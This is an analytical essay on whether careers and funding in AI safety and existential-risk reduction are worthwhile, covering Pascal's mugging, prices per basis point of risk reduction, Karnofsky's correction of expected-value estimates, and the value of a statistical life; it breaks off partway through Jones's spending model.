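Even 49.6 microdooms is only about a 1 in 20,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. Some people think it is a mistake to build a career on odds like that, and often call the argument for doing so a "Pascal's mugging".

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, coined the term "Pascal's mugging". The philosopher Nick Bostrom later turned the idea into a story, which Balfour summarises in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*. An unarmed mugger asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises him an astronomically large reward. Pascal thinks the promise is very unlikely to be true. But he maximises expected value, and the mugger can always name a reward large enough to outweigh his doubts, so he hands over the wallet. Balfour adds a second version, in which the mugger appeals to research on existential risk and to humanity's long-term potential.

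Counting only living people limits how far a larger reward can make up for a smaller probability. With 8.2 billion lives at stake, a 1 in 8.2 billion chance of saving everyone is worth one expected life, and a 1 in 10²⁰ chance is worth practically nothing. Pascal's mugging requires a reward that can grow without limit, so the worry is most serious for arguments that count future generations.

AI safety work can be a Pascal's mugging even if the probability of doom is high, though its defenders often answer that it can't. Thornley (2026) shows this with an example in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, published on the forum LessWrong in April. In the example, God will toss a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven if it lands heads or to hell if it lands tails. A stranger in an alley offers to make the coin land heads in exchange for your wallet. The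 chance of hell is 50 per cent, but the chance that handing over the wallet will change the outcome is minute. The offer is no better if the coin is replaced, as a reader suggested, with an asteroid that has an even chance of hitting the Earth.

The argument therefore depends on the individual's chance of making a difference. Thornley thinks this chance is high enough in AI safety, because the situation is still open and the reader is "at most like 4 degrees of separation" from presidents and the heads of AI companies. This is the weakest part of the post, because a great many people are within four introductions of a president and most of them have never affected a policy.

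Readers make better arguments in the comments. One points out that the conversation is often about what a government should do. The United States could plausibly change the outcome even if one citizen couldn't, so a high p(doom) does answer the objection in that setting. Another argues that small chances are worth taking when they add up. If 10,000 people each cut the risk by one microdoom, together they cut it by a full percentage point, and it would be odd for each to refuse because their own share was small. This argument applies to research only if the field as a whole is making progress. If its methods will fail on more capable systems, having 10,000 people work on them won't reduce the risk any more than having one.

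### Airline pilots and voters

Lewis (2023), in "Most* small probabilities aren't pascalian", defends acting on small probabilities by pointing out that people already do. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, and a failure causes a fatal crash on fewer than one flight in a million. Pilots still rehearse for engine failure in simulators and plan for it before each take-off. Any single rehearsal reduces the risk by far less than one in a million, but nobody considers this a case of Pascal's mugging.

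Voting is similar. The chance of casting the decisive vote among n voters is between 1/n and 10/n, depending on how close the election is. With more than 10 million voters, it is below one in a million. The usual altruistic case for voting is that a better government helps millions of people, which makes up for the small chance. Someone who dismissed all one-in-a-million chances would have to dismiss that case too.

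Lewis therefore proposes one in a million as a cautious threshold, above which nobody should raise the objection. The logarithmic model is well above it. Hazem's original inputs fall below it, but so does a single pilot's rehearsal, and Lewis accepts that the threshold depends on how the activity is divided up. For example, crossing a British road once without looking carries, on a rough estimate, about an 8-in-a-million risk of injury, but doing so every day for 70 years carries a risk of nearly 20 per cent.

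These comparisons don't show that a career in AI safety is a good choice. Lewis allows that people may overspend on airline safety or vote more than is worthwhile. He claims that someone who thinks so should show with a calculation that the effort isn't worthwhile, rather than dismiss it in advance because the probability is small.

A commenter on the essay drew the boundary elsewhere, at probabilities that nobody has good grounds for and that could be wrong by many orders of magnitude. In the commenter's first example, as elections get larger, the chance of deciding the result falls in proportion to the number of voters, but the number of people affected rises in proportion, so the case for voting stays just as good however small the chance becomes. The commenter would also accept a one-in-a-trillion chance that a new telescope would avert extinction, if astronomers had shown it from long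 observation.

The distinction is less favorable to AI safety than Lewis's threshold. Forty-nine in a million is not tiny, but it comes from a guessed 20 points and a guessed logarithm, whereas the pilots' one in a million comes from millions of flights. Lewis agrees that weak support should count against an estimate. He would lower the number, perhaps by orders of magnitude, and then use it in the ordinary way. Holden Karnofsky's method for correcting estimates, covered in the next section, does this formally.

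### Errors larger than the estimate

When a small probability is poorly supported, the expected value calculated from it can be far off. The 2024 survey of the effective altruism movement asked respondents to choose between preventing the loss of 1,000 years of healthy life for certain and a 1.5 per cent chance of preventing the loss of 100,000. The gamble has the higher expected value, at 1,500 years. One respondent objected that most real-world probabilities could be off by about a percentage point. With an error of that size, the gamble's expected value could be anywhere from 500 to 2,500 years, while that of the safe option would barely change.

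Another participant replied that such an error makes no difference if it is equally likely in either direction, because the average is still 1.5 per cent. The arithmetic is correct, but people who propose an untested scheme more often overstate its chances than understate them. The reply also doesn't apply to errors that multiply. Suppose a researcher's effect is equally likely to be 5, 50 or 500 microdooms. The middle value is 50, but the average is 185, and nine-tenths of that average comes from the 500-microdoom case, which is the hardest to check.

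The problem is worse for one researcher than in the survey. Fifty microdooms is 0.005 percentage points, so an error of one percentage point would be 200 times as large. The researcher's work might also raise extinction risk, whereas the survey's gamble could at worst do nothing.

### When the work might do harm

Yudkowsky told Hazem that the whole difficulty was making one's impact positive rather than negative. He thought even a neutral impact was hard to achieve, since useless work takes attention away from useful work. Michael Dickens added that much past safety research had made AI easier to commercialise and so sped up its development. Readers of Taylor's model said that safety research can also do harm by giving decision-makers false confidence, and that warnings about powerful AI may have inspired people to found the companies now building it.

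Hazem suggested assuming a 90 per cent chance that the research cuts the risk by 10 per cent per doubling and a 10 per cent chance that it raises the risk by as much. The average is then a cut of 8 per cent per doubling, which is little different from 10 per cent.

A model built by the research organisation Rethink Priorities includes the possibility of harm from the start. Its default settings for a very large AI safety project give a 97.3 per cent chance of no effect. If there is an effect, it has a 70 per cent chance of being good and a 30 per cent chance of being bad, and a bad effect is 30 per cent as large as a good one. So the project has a 2.7% × 0.7 = 1.89 per cent chance of doing good and a 2.7% × 0.3 = 0.81 per cent chance of doing harm. If success would cut the risk of extinction by one basis point, the expected number of deaths averted is

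(0.0189 × 820,000) − (0.0081 × 246,000) = 15,498 − 1,993 ≈ 13,500.

If the harm could be as large as the benefit, the figure would be about 8,900.

Both results are positive, but some people dislike gambles that will probably achieve nothing and might do damage. Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* adapts a theory by the philosopher Lara Buchak to represent this attitude. A simple version raises the probability of doing at least as well as each outcome to a power *a*, where *a* is greater than one. The weight on success falls from 0.0189 to 0.0189^a. The probability of avoiding harm, 0.9919, becomes 0.9919^a, so the weight on harm rises from 0.0081 to 1 − 0.9919^a.

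We can calculate the power, a, from an easier choice. Suppose someone would choose a chance of saving 1,000 people over saving 10 for certain only if the chance were at least 5 per cent. Then 0.05^a × 1,000 = 10, so a is about 1.54. The table applies the same method to people with other thresholds.

| Smallest acceptable chance of saving 1,000 instead of 10 for certain | Value of the project if harm is 30% as large as benefit | Value if harm is as large as benefit |
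|---|---|---|
| 1% (no risk aversion) | 13,500 | 8,900 |
| 3% | 1,900 | −4,200 |
| 5% | −1,200 | −8,400 |
| 10% | −3,700 | −12,900 |

The figures are expected deaths averted, adjusted for risk aversion, and a negative figure means that doing nothing is better. The person who insists on 5 per cent would reject the project under either assumption. In a Twitter poll by Laura Duffy of Rethink Priorities, about a third of the risk-averse respondents wanted even more than 5 per cent.

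The table is generous because it counts any reduction in the probability of extinction as a success. Someone who cares only about actually preventing a catastrophe has a much lower chance of success, since a one-basis-point reduction prevents one in only 1 case out of 10,000. Rethink Priorities found that, on this stricter view, a person with a threshold of 3 per cent would fund none of the existential-risk projects it had modelled.

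Risk aversion can also favour such projects. The risk aversion in the table concerns one's own record, whereas Kent's argument about the collider concerned how bad the world might become. When Rethink Priorities modelled a wish to avoid the worst states of the world, work on extinction risk kept its high value as long as its effects lasted for many thousands of years and the probabilities weren't in doubt. A donor should probably care more about the state of the world than about their own record, in which case the negative numbers matter less.

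A large funder has another reason to discount them. Among 1,000 independent projects like this one, about 19 would do good and 8 would do harm, and the harmful ones would have only a 1 or 2 per cent chance of outnumbering the good ones. The projects may not be independent, though. If safety research does harm by making AI products easier to sell, most projects have that effect, and funding 1,000 of them would multiply the damage. Dickens advised Hazem that nobody should start a career in the field without a theory of why earlier safety work had done harm and a plan to avoid repeating it. He thought building that theory mattered more than adjusting the model's inputs.

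## The price of a 0.01 per cent cut in existential risk

In November 2021 Linchuan Zhang, a researcher at Rethink Priorities, asked on the Effective Altruism Forum how much the effective altruism movement should pay to cut existential risk by 0.01 percentage points, or one basis point. Zhang hoped the answer would help set research priorities. For example, if a basis point is worth X dollars and asteroids carry a one-in-a-million existential risk this century, removing that whole risk is worth X/100 dollars, and nobody should spend long on asteroid defences that would cost much more.

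With 8 billion people alive, cutting existential risk by 0.01 percentage points prevents 800,000 expected deaths. Dividing the price of that cut by 800,000 gives the cost per expected life saved among people alive today.

| Source of the price | Dollars per basis point | Dollars per present life |
|---|---|---|
| Ajeya Cotra, reporting a conservative estimate by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy | 20 billion | 25,000 |
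| A commenter called Khorton, who valued 7 billion lives at 5,000 dollars each | 3.5 billion | 4,375 |
| A respondent's "very rough gut estimate" | 1 billion | 1,250 |
| A respondent's guess at what the movement's last 2 billion dollars achieve | 154 million | 193 |
| Zhang, for projects with solid estimates | 100 million | 125 |
| A respondent's first answer, for well-directed money | 50 million | 63 |
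| The same respondent on reflection | 25 million | 31 |
| A later commenter, on work to slow down AI | 1 million | 1.25 |

The usual benchmark for such prices comes from GiveWell, which looks for the charities that do the most good per dollar. Its *Our Top Charities*, updated in September 2025, gives average costs per life saved ranging from 3,500 dollars for vitamin A supplements to 5,500 dollars for mosquito nets. Multiplying these costs by 800,000 lives gives 2.8 to 4.4 billion dollars per basis point.

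The answers fall on both sides of that range. A donor who cares only about people alive today should buy vitamin A if a basis point costs 20 billion dollars, because the same money would save about seven times as many of them. If a basis point costs 100 million dollars, the donor should pay for it instead, because it saves lives at 1/28 of the cost per life.

Cotra's figure differs from the others. It came from an Open Philanthropy exercise on whether work for the long-term future could absorb a very large amount of money, and it was an estimate for research to speed up the response to new pathogens. Her colleagues chose that research because it seemed robust, and they meant the estimate to be cautious. She thought work on AI was better value.

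The last column also makes existential risk work look like a cheaper way to save people now alive than it is, because it counts every existential catastrophe as extinction. If half the risk is of catastrophes that kill nobody, Zhang's 125 dollars becomes 250. Some projects, such as refuges where a few survivors could start again, would save the species but not many people. GiveWell's charities also mostly save young children, who have more years ahead of them than the average person.

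The commenter who gave the 1-million-dollar price argued for a correction in the other direction. If AI is going to kill everyone in five years, a child saved from malaria gains five years instead of about 40, so a malaria charity would have to be eight times cheaper to compete. The factor of eight applies only if extinction is certain. If the chance is 10 per cent, the child still gains 36.5 years on average, and the correction is less than 10 per cent.

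### Where the prices came from

Zhang worked backwards from a single project. Funders had first rejected it and later thought it worth supporting, though they had learned little new in between, and Zhang took its apparent price as a sign of their funding threshold. When a reader asked which project it was, Zhang declined to say.

The figure of 154 million dollars per basis point came from a respondent who supposed that the movement had 50 billion dollars and guessed the risk of catastrophe over the next century if it lost various amounts. The guesses were 10 per cent with no loss, 10.13 per cent with 2 billion dollars gone, and 17 per cent with everything gone. The figure is the last 2 billion dollars divided by the 13 basis points of risk they removed. On the same guesses, the whole 50 billion removed 700 basis points, at an average of 71 million each. The last 2 billion bought less per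 dollar because of diminishing returns, and a donor deciding where to send the next dollar needs the higher price.

Another respondent used a reversal test, which asks whether someone who would buy at a price would also sell at it. The respondent was comfortable saying that 50 million dollars of well-directed money could buy a basis point. But taking 100 million from existing organisations in exchange for "a single measly basis point" seemed a terrible trade, given that one of the main funds in the area had spent less than 6 million in its history. The respondent therefore lowered the estimate to 25 million for well-directed money and 50 million for typical spending. Zhang similarly found that taking money from Open Philanthropy's reserves seemed much less painful than taking it from working organisations, although a dollar ought to be worth the same in both places.

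The price can also be estimated from other grants. One reader started from a guess by Benjamin Todd, of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, that grants from a fund for the long-term future do 10 to 100 times as much good as grants for global health. If 4,250 dollars saves one child, the same money given to the fund would save 10 to 100 people, so saving 800,000 people would cost between 34 and 340 million dollars. The reader correctly called this a "wrong method", because it assumes the cost-effectiveness it is supposed to measure.

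Many of the answers lie between 100 million and 1 billion dollars, but they weren't very independent. Zhang took some comfort from other people having reached similar numbers independently, yet the respondent who ran the reversal test had read Zhang's answer and was disagreeing with it. SoGive, an organisation that advises donors, later proposed about 1 billion dollars as a tentative standard because it was the median of a set of such answers. In September 2022 Zhang added a warning that the figures were off-the-cuff and that large decisions based on them would probably produce "information cascades", in which people copy each other's guesses and mistake the agreement for evidence.

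### A fund that never opened

Zhang's *.01% Fund* (2022) proposed using this price to choose grants. The fund would invite research projects and start-ups that, if everything went well, could cut existential risk by at least one basis point, at a cost of $100 million to $1 billion per basis point. It would give each between $30,000 and $10 million in initial funding, and larger funders would take over the successful ones. Zhang thought a clear target would encourage more ambitious projects and train grant-makers to judge numerical claims.

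The condition "if everything went well" matters because a 1 in 10 chance of success turns a price of 100 million dollars into an expected price of 1 billion.

A commenter asked Zhang to list some existing projects and how much each had reduced the risk. Zhang had no estimates to hand. Most work so far, Zhang said, had gone into building the movement and setting priorities, and people working on AI lacked the "strategic clarity" to say confidently whether they were raising or lowering the risk. The fund would mostly have avoided funding AI work for that reason. People who quote its price range in arguments about AI are using a figure Zhang intended mainly for other risks.

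Another commenter pointed out that the size of a cut in basis points depends on all the other risks. Suppose engineered pandemics carry a 1 per cent risk of extinction and are the only threat to humanity. A project that removes the pandemic risk cuts the total risk by 100 basis points. Now add an independent 99 per cent risk from AI. The total risk is 1 − (0.99 × 0.01) = 99.01 per cent with the pandemic risk and 99 per cent without it, so the same project cuts the total by only one basis point. Somebody who is very pessimistic about AI should therefore pay much less for protection against pandemics. Two funders who agree on everything about a laboratory can value a project to make it safer a hundredfold differently because they disagree about AI.

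By September 2022 Zhang had no plans to launch the fund, and thought there were more reasons to put the cost of a basis point above the proposed range than below it.

### What a basis point is worth and what it costs

Zhang asked what funders should be willing to pay for a basis point of risk reduction, but some people read the answers as reports of what one costs. In 2022 a forum user compared several causes by their cost per present life saved and entered 125 to 1,250 dollars for existential risk, taking the figures from the proposed fund. A commenter objected that nobody had shown that any project could deliver at that price. Announcing that GiveWell should support charities that save a life for 500 dollars would not create such a charity.

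Sempere (2026), in *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, a review written some years before its publication in July, separates three questions about the price of reducing existential risk and thinks that confusing them has inflated the apparent value of many projects. The first, which governments ask, is what the lives saved are worth in money. The second is how much a donor could pay before malaria nets became the better purchase, and Khorton's 3.5 billion dollars is an answer to that. The third is how cheaply the best available projects can reduce the risk, and a donor who has already settled on existential risk needs to ask only this one. For example, Sempere once estimated that a good pair of headphones was worth at least 6,000 dollars in better mood and productivity, but excellent ones cost less than 500, so paying 6,000 would be foolish.

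The review rates ten ways of finding a price. Randomised trials, the standard method in medicine, come first but are impossible here, because nobody can start a set of worlds, protect half of them and count how many survive. Even if somebody could, a trial would need about 140 million worlds in each group to distinguish a 10 per cent risk from a 9.99 per cent one by the usual statistical standards in medicine.

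A trial could measure a more immediate outcome, such as whether a training fellowship leads people into safety research. Sempere suggests comparing applicants who were narrowly accepted with those who were narrowly rejected. Even with a perfect result, the funder would still have to guess how much one more researcher lowers the risk, and most organisations in the field are too small or too unusual to provide a sample. That leaves funders to estimate by judgement, and Sempere admits that a person who pushes this method far enough may stop believing the result.

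The review settles on rough thresholds instead of a single price.

| Threshold | How Sempere gets it | Dollars per basis point | Dollars per present life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund eagerly if cheaper | The field's 3 to 15 billion dollars, spread over a total risk of 7 to 30 per cent | 5.4 million | 7 |
| Fund if cheaper | The cost of technical AI safety research so far, divided by its effect (median) | 27 million | 33 |
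| Reject if dearer | 10 to 100 million people paid for 5 to 50 years to remove a certain doom | 3 billion | 3,750 |

The lowest threshold assumes that the field would willingly spend everything it has to remove the whole risk. The highest is based on the cost of the largest effort Sempere can imagine humanity making. A project above that price couldn't solve the problem even if the whole world funded it, which Sempere treats as a sign of gross waste or of a Pascal's mugging. By coincidence, that price is close to GiveWell's cost per life, so a donor who counts only living people and uses bed nets as the benchmark would reject roughly the same projects.

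The middle threshold shows how much can depend on the choice of average. Sempere assumes that between 300 and 10,000 people have worked on AI safety for three to seven years each, at 70,000 to 150,000 dollars a year, and have cut the risk by between 0.01 and 2 percentage points. Across thousands of random draws from these ranges, the median cost is 27 million dollars per basis point, but the mean is 94 billion, because in a few draws the researchers achieved almost nothing, which makes the cost per basis point extremely high. Averaging the number of basis points per million dollars instead gives 0.136, or one basis point for every 7.4 million dollars.

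So the same guesses produce a price per present life of 9 dollars, 33 dollars or 117,000 dollars, and only the last is higher than the price for GiveWell's charities. The 9-dollar figure is the relevant one for a funder with a fixed budget who wants the largest expected cut in risk, because it comes from averaging what a dollar buys. But it depends heavily on the draws in which the field has done very well, and the model leaves out the possibility, which Sempere takes seriously, that safety research has made things worse.

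Mistakes are also hard to notice at this scale. Sempere reports that, under the default settings in Rethink Priorities' model, a project costing 8 to 20 billion dollars cuts existential risk by 0.6 per cent, and he converts this to 1.6 to 4 million dollars per basis point. If the 0.6 per cent is an absolute cut, it equals 60 basis points, and the correct price is 133 to 333 million dollars per basis point, about 83 times higher. Both prices fall within the range that people had already proposed.

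### Karnofsky's correction

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell, had objected to this way of choosing causes ten years before Zhang asked the question. He had met many people who thought that charities working to prevent human extinction must be the best, because saving humanity is so valuable that any imaginable chance of success would be enough. In GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011), he argued that a rough estimate needs correcting even when it is as likely to be too low as too high.

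His simplest example is a choice between a restaurant with three reviews averaging five stars and one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the second more. The website BeerAdvocate applied the same reasoning to beers by giving each one ten imaginary reviews at the site's average score, which was 3.66. Under that rule, three five-star reviews produce a score of (3 × 5 + 10 × 3.66) / 13 = 3.97, while 200 reviews averaging 4.75 produce 4.70. The imaginary reviews represent what a drinker knows about beer in general before reading about a particular one.

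For charities, Karnofsky replaced the number of reviews with the likely size of the error. Let the prior, meaning what a donor believes before seeing the estimate, be a bell curve with mean m₀ and standard deviation s₀. Let the estimate be m₁, with an error whose standard deviation is s₁. Bayes' rule then gives an average of the two means, each weighted by the inverse of its variance:

adjusted value = (m₀/s₀² + m₁/s₁²) / (1/s₀² + 1/s₁²).

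Suppose the prior for how much good an action does has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so that one unit is the typical spread among a person's actions. Someone claims that a donation is worth 100 units, with a standard error of 10. The adjusted value is (0 + 100/100) / (1 + 1/100) = 1/1.01, or about 0.99 units, which is 99 per cent less than the claim.

| Estimate | Standard deviation of the error | Adjusted value |
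|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 4.0 |
| 100 | 1 | 50 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.01 |

A well-supported estimate of 5 ranks above a poorly supported estimate of 100. The estimate in the third row is discounted heavily, even though an error of 10 seems small beside 100, because of the prior. Under that prior, a true value of 100 lies a hundred standard deviations from anything the donor has experienced, while an error of 100 in the estimate is only ten standard deviations out, so it is far easier to believe that the estimate is wrong.

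In the last row the error is as large as the estimate. For any such estimate X, the formula gives X/(X² + 1), which shrinks as X grows. Karnofsky used this result to answer Pascal's mugging, since it makes a larger promise with no better evidence behind it worth less. He contrasted it with the common habit of assuming that an argument is 99.99 per cent likely to be wrong and multiplying X by the remaining 0.01 per cent. The result, 0.0001 × X, still grows with X.

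Toby Ord, whose estimates of existential risk appear in several of these calculations, replied beneath the post. He agreed that donors should adjust estimates towards a prior, and said that he and his colleagues did so informally. He thought Karnofsky had conflated maximising expected value with using unadjusted estimates to do it, and had refuted only the latter. Ord also denied that bell curves suit extreme cases, which matters for estimates involving basis points.

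Costs per life vary by factors of ten and more, so it is natural to apply the correction to their logarithms, as Karnofsky suggested one could. Suppose a donor thinks an ordinary charity spends about 100,000 dollars to save a life, then hears that a project can cut existential risk at 125 dollars a life, a figure that could easily be ten times too low or too high. If the donor's prior is that charities rarely differ from the ordinary one by much more than a factor of three, the estimate gets a fifth of the weight, and the adjusted median cost is about 26,000 dollars a life. If the prior allows differences of a factor of ten, the estimate gets half the weight and the median is about 3,500 dollars. If the donor instead averages the number of lives a dollar might save, the two figures fall to about 15,000 and 940 dollars.

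GiveWell's charities rank above the project in the first case and below it in the second. The donor's estimate and opinion of its quality are the same in both cases, and the only difference is the donor's belief about how much charities vary. The logarithmic version also lacks the neat answer to the mugger, because when the error is a fixed factor, a larger claim always gets a larger adjusted value, though the adjusted value grows more slowly than the claim.

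Karnofsky accepted that people can seldom write down a defensible prior. He didn't know, for example, whether to compare a deworming charity with other deworming charities, all health charities or everything people do to help others. He used the mathematics mainly to justify habits, such as demanding more evidence when someone asks more of him and trusting conclusions that several unrelated lines of analysis support. The cluster of answers to Zhang's question has little support of that last kind.

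Dario Amodei, who now heads Anthropic, did the mathematics for the post. In the comments he went further than Ord and argued that explicit expected values are often the wrong level of description, like explaining the Second World War by simulating elementary particles. He also doubted that he would ever face a practical choice between a charity working on existential risk and one working on poverty, because the technologies in question seemed too distant and too poorly understood for anyone to act on. That was a reasonable view in 2011, and it shows how fast the inputs to these calculations can change.

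### Sequence thinking and cluster thinking

Karnofsky returned to the subject with less algebra in GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014). Sequence thinking means building one model of the decision, putting a best guess into each step and accepting the result. Cluster thinking means looking at the decision from several angles, noting what each one implies, and giving more weight to the angles that seem less likely to be mistaken.

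He illustrates the difference with a charity that vaccinates children and another that does research to make space colonisation more likely. The sequence thinker estimates lives saved per dollar for both, then adjusts the estimates. They halve the vaccine estimate because the evidence is optimistic and halve it again for doubts about the organisation, which leaves a quarter. They cut the space estimate by 95 per cent because it is speculative, then by 75 per cent for doubts about the organisation, 80 per cent because experts prefer vaccines and 95 per cent for the poor record of such projects, which leaves 1 part in 8,000. The space charity still wins if its original estimate was more than 2,000 times higher, which it easily could be if it counts enough future lives.

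The cluster thinker considers the same facts and picks the vaccines. The calculation in favour of space counts as one point for that charity, but a weak one because it is so uncertain. Under what Karnofsky calls "sandboxing", an uncertain argument that one cause is 100,000 times better than another gets no more weight than an uncertain argument that it is ten times better. Expert opinion, the quality of the organisation and the record of similar charities all favour vaccines, and the cluster thinker has more confidence in each of these than in the calculation.

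He prefers this method when making decisions mainly because one missing or badly estimated step can ruin a long calculation, and such errors usually make the unusual plan look better than it is. He adds that good forecasters tend to combine several models and distrust any that gives a very different answer from the others.

The drawback of cluster thinking is that it can make a person nearly impossible to argue with. Karnofsky describes telling people that he sees no problem with their reasoning but isn't placing much weight on it. He concedes that the method can give "this charity seems better run" as much weight as "that charity's goal is 200 billion times as important", which looks absurd when the second statement is true. He recommends sequence thinking for discussion and for finding new ideas, because it exposes assumptions and allows surprising conclusions. A price per basis point is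 a very pure example of sequence thinking. On Karnofsky's account, it could be a good reason to investigate a project but not, on its own, to fund it.

### The case for writing the number down

A funder that declines to estimate how much a project would reduce extinction risk still makes an implicit judgement about it. Suppose a foundation turns down an AI safety project and instead spends 100 million dollars on malaria treatment, saving 25,000 people at 4,000 dollars a life. If it cares only about people alive today and wants to save as many as it can, it has in effect judged that the project would cut the risk of extinction by less than 25,000 in 8 billion, or about a thirtieth of a basis point. The foundation may well be right, but its staff might have argued about that figure more carefully if someone had written it down.

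Zhang defended the proposed fund this way. A critic could say that asking applicants for numbers would attract inflated ones, and that the fund might pay for projects whose claimed benefits added up to saving ten Earths. Coverage Critic's *The optimizers curse wrong way reductions* (2019) connects Karnofsky's argument to this problem, which decision analysts call the optimiser's curse. The option with the highest estimate tends to be one whose estimate is too high. If 100 projects are equally good and each estimate is typically off by a factor of ten, the best-looking project will appear about 300 times better than it is.

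Zhang answered that people who judge projects in words suffer from the same curse without noticing it. A grant-maker who reads 100 enthusiastic proposals and funds the most exciting one has also selected for exaggeration, and nobody can add up verbal claims to check whether together they promise to save more than one Earth. This seems right, but people give numbers more authority than adjectives. A commenter on the proposal said that ALLFED, a charity that plans how to feed people after a global catastrophe, had lost the goodwill of some funders because its estimates of its own cost-effectiveness looked exaggerated.

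Jonah Sinick, a former GiveWell employee, argued in the 2011 discussion that the best ways of doing good may be thousands of times better than merely good ones, and that intuition is bad at telling a thousand from a million. A donor who relies on a general sense that both nets and AI safety are worthwhile could miss nearly all of the difference between them.

A rough estimate is sometimes good enough. Zhang's price of 100 million dollars per basis point could be 28 times too low before vitamin A became the cheaper way to save living people. A price of 1 million dollars could be 2,800 times too low, but a price of 1 billion could be only 2.8 times too low, which is too small a margin to rely on for a guess of this kind. Karnofsky would object that dividing by a round number is the ad hoc discount he warned about, since the proper correction depends on how weak the evidence is and how surprising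 the claim is. That is a good reason not to stop there, but a funder who knows the break-even point can ask whether the estimate is likely to be 28 times too optimistic, which is easier to answer than what the true price is.

### What funders said in 2025 and 2026

Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, describes its back-of-the-envelope calculations as rough models that help staff compare a grant's benefits with its cost (*How We Use Back-of-the-Envelope Calculations in Our Grantmaking*, 2025). Hickman's *Guide to Back-of-the-Envelope Calculations for Global Health and Wellbeing* (2025) adds that staff also consider things that are hard to model, such as the quality of a grantee's leadership.

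Coefficient Giving's *Cost-Effectiveness* sets a minimum standard of roughly one year of healthy life for every 50 dollars. In one example, staff considered a 350,000-dollar grant to develop a cheap scanner that detects lead in paint. They weighed the chances that the scanner would work, that regulators would use it and that paint makers would respond by using less lead. They estimated a gain of 23,000 healthy years, at about 15 dollars each, and made the grant. Coefficient Giving will also accept long odds, such as a 10 per cent chance of a return 15 times the minimum. But it calls its numbers "only tools to aid in decision-making" and warns that relying on models can lead to overvaluing whatever is easy to measure.

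That standard implies a price for a basis point, although Coefficient Giving doesn't calculate one there and developed its methods mostly for global health. If the average person has 40 healthy years left, 50 dollars per healthy year comes to 2,000 dollars a life and 1.6 billion dollars per basis point. Zhang's whole range would meet the standard if projects could deliver at those prices.

GiveWell relies more heavily on its estimates of cost per life saved, which influence where very large sums go. Coefficient Giving renewed its support in December 2025 partly because GiveWell estimated that earlier grants had saved over 100,000 lives (*Allocating $175M to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2026*, 2025).

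GiveWell publishes a charity's cost per item delivered and its cost per life saved. Mosquito nets cost about 6 dollars each and can be counted, and many good studies have measured how much they reduce deaths. A funder of AI safety can count papers and trained researchers, but has no studies that link them to the risk of extinction.

In *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant answered no but argued that people should put more work into quantifying their beliefs. The grant-maker Claire Zabel wrote there in September 2025 that AI changes much faster than global health, so each estimate goes out of date sooner and is less useful while it is current. In April 2026 another participant said they had co-written a cost-effectiveness analysis of AI safety YouTubers. The funding platform Manifund planned no more of these analyses, but a newer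 project, grantmaking.ai, was looking for people to produce them on a larger scale.

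## Government spending and the value of a statistical life

A donor who can save a life for 5,000 dollars has little reason to pay more. Governments use a much higher figure, which economists call the value of a statistical life, when they judge whether a safety rule is worth its cost. In the United States, it is about 10 million dollars per expected death averted.

The value of a statistical life is based on what people would pay to reduce small risks of death. The US Environmental Protection Agency's guide *Mortality Risk Valuation* gives an example in which 100,000 people would each pay an average of 100 dollars to lower their own risk of dying in the next year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay 10 million dollars to prevent one expected death, and that total is the value of a statistical life in this example.

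Economists estimate what people would pay to reduce their risk of death by asking them or by watching what they do, such as buying smoke detectors or accepting dangerous jobs for higher wages. If a job carries an extra 1-in-10,000 risk of death a year and pays an extra 1,000 dollars a year, then 10,000 such workers together earn an extra 10 million dollars for one expected death. The EPA based its standard figure on 26 studies, 21 of them about wages. Agencies raise their values as prices and incomes grow. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives 9.1 million dollars for 2012 and 14.2 million for 2025.

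EPA stresses that the value of a statistical life does not estimate what anyone would pay to prevent a particular person's certain death. A country might spend far more than 10 million dollars to rescue one trapped miner, and the miner would probably pay everything he had. EPA once proposed the name "value of mortality risk reduction" because the old one sounds like a mugger's demand for "your money or your life". According to Resources' *Rethinking the Value of a Statistical Life*, no new name has replaced it.

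### A one-in-a-million cut for 3.3 billion dollars

The simplest application to AI counts only Americans. If AI might kill all 330 million of them, a one-in-a-million cut in the probability averts 330 expected deaths, and its value is

330,000,000 × 0.000001 × 10 million dollars = 3.3 billion dollars.

That is 10 dollars a person, the same rate as in EPA's example. The figure is the cut's value to Americans, not its cost. At the same rate, a cut of one basis point would be worth 330 billion dollars, at least 300 times any price in the range that Zhang suggested for philanthropists.

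The multiplication overstates what people would pay to avoid larger risks. Avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death would be worth 100,000 dollars a person, which is more than the US economy produces per person in a year (about 85,000 dollars). Avoiding a 50 per cent risk would be worth 5 million dollars, but 40 years of income at 85,000 dollars is only 3.4 million. For certain extinction the total would be 3,300 trillion dollars, over 100 times annual US GDP. People who have already given up much of their income need the rest more, so they will pay less for each further cut in risk.

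The studies used to estimate the value of a statistical life mostly concern risks of around 1 in 10,000. EPA (2024) describes the agency's policies as making "marginal changes in relatively small risks", and the agency's earlier guide puts the largest of these at about 1 in 1,000 a year.

### Jones's model

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) begins with Covid-19. The United States gave up about 4 per cent of GDP through reduced economic activity when it faced a mortality risk of around 0.3 per cent. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade or two is at least that large, so similar spending might be worthwhile.

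The comparison is only suggestive. About 1.3 million Americans died of Covid despite the lost output, so the two percentages don't show how many deaths it prevented. Jones, an economist at Stanford, grants that there is little reason to think 4 per cent was the right amount. The argument depends more on the value of life. If avoiding a 1 per cent risk is worth 100,000 dollars a person, and the danger arrives within 20 years, people could justify paying 5,000 dollars each a year, or roughly 5 per cent of GDP, to remove it.

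Jones then builds a model in which money removes only part of the risk. A typical American divides income between consumption and reducing AI risk for ten years. At the end of that time, AI either kills everyone or the danger is over. The person chooses the spending, x, that maximises

u(y − x) + (1 − δ(x)) × βV.

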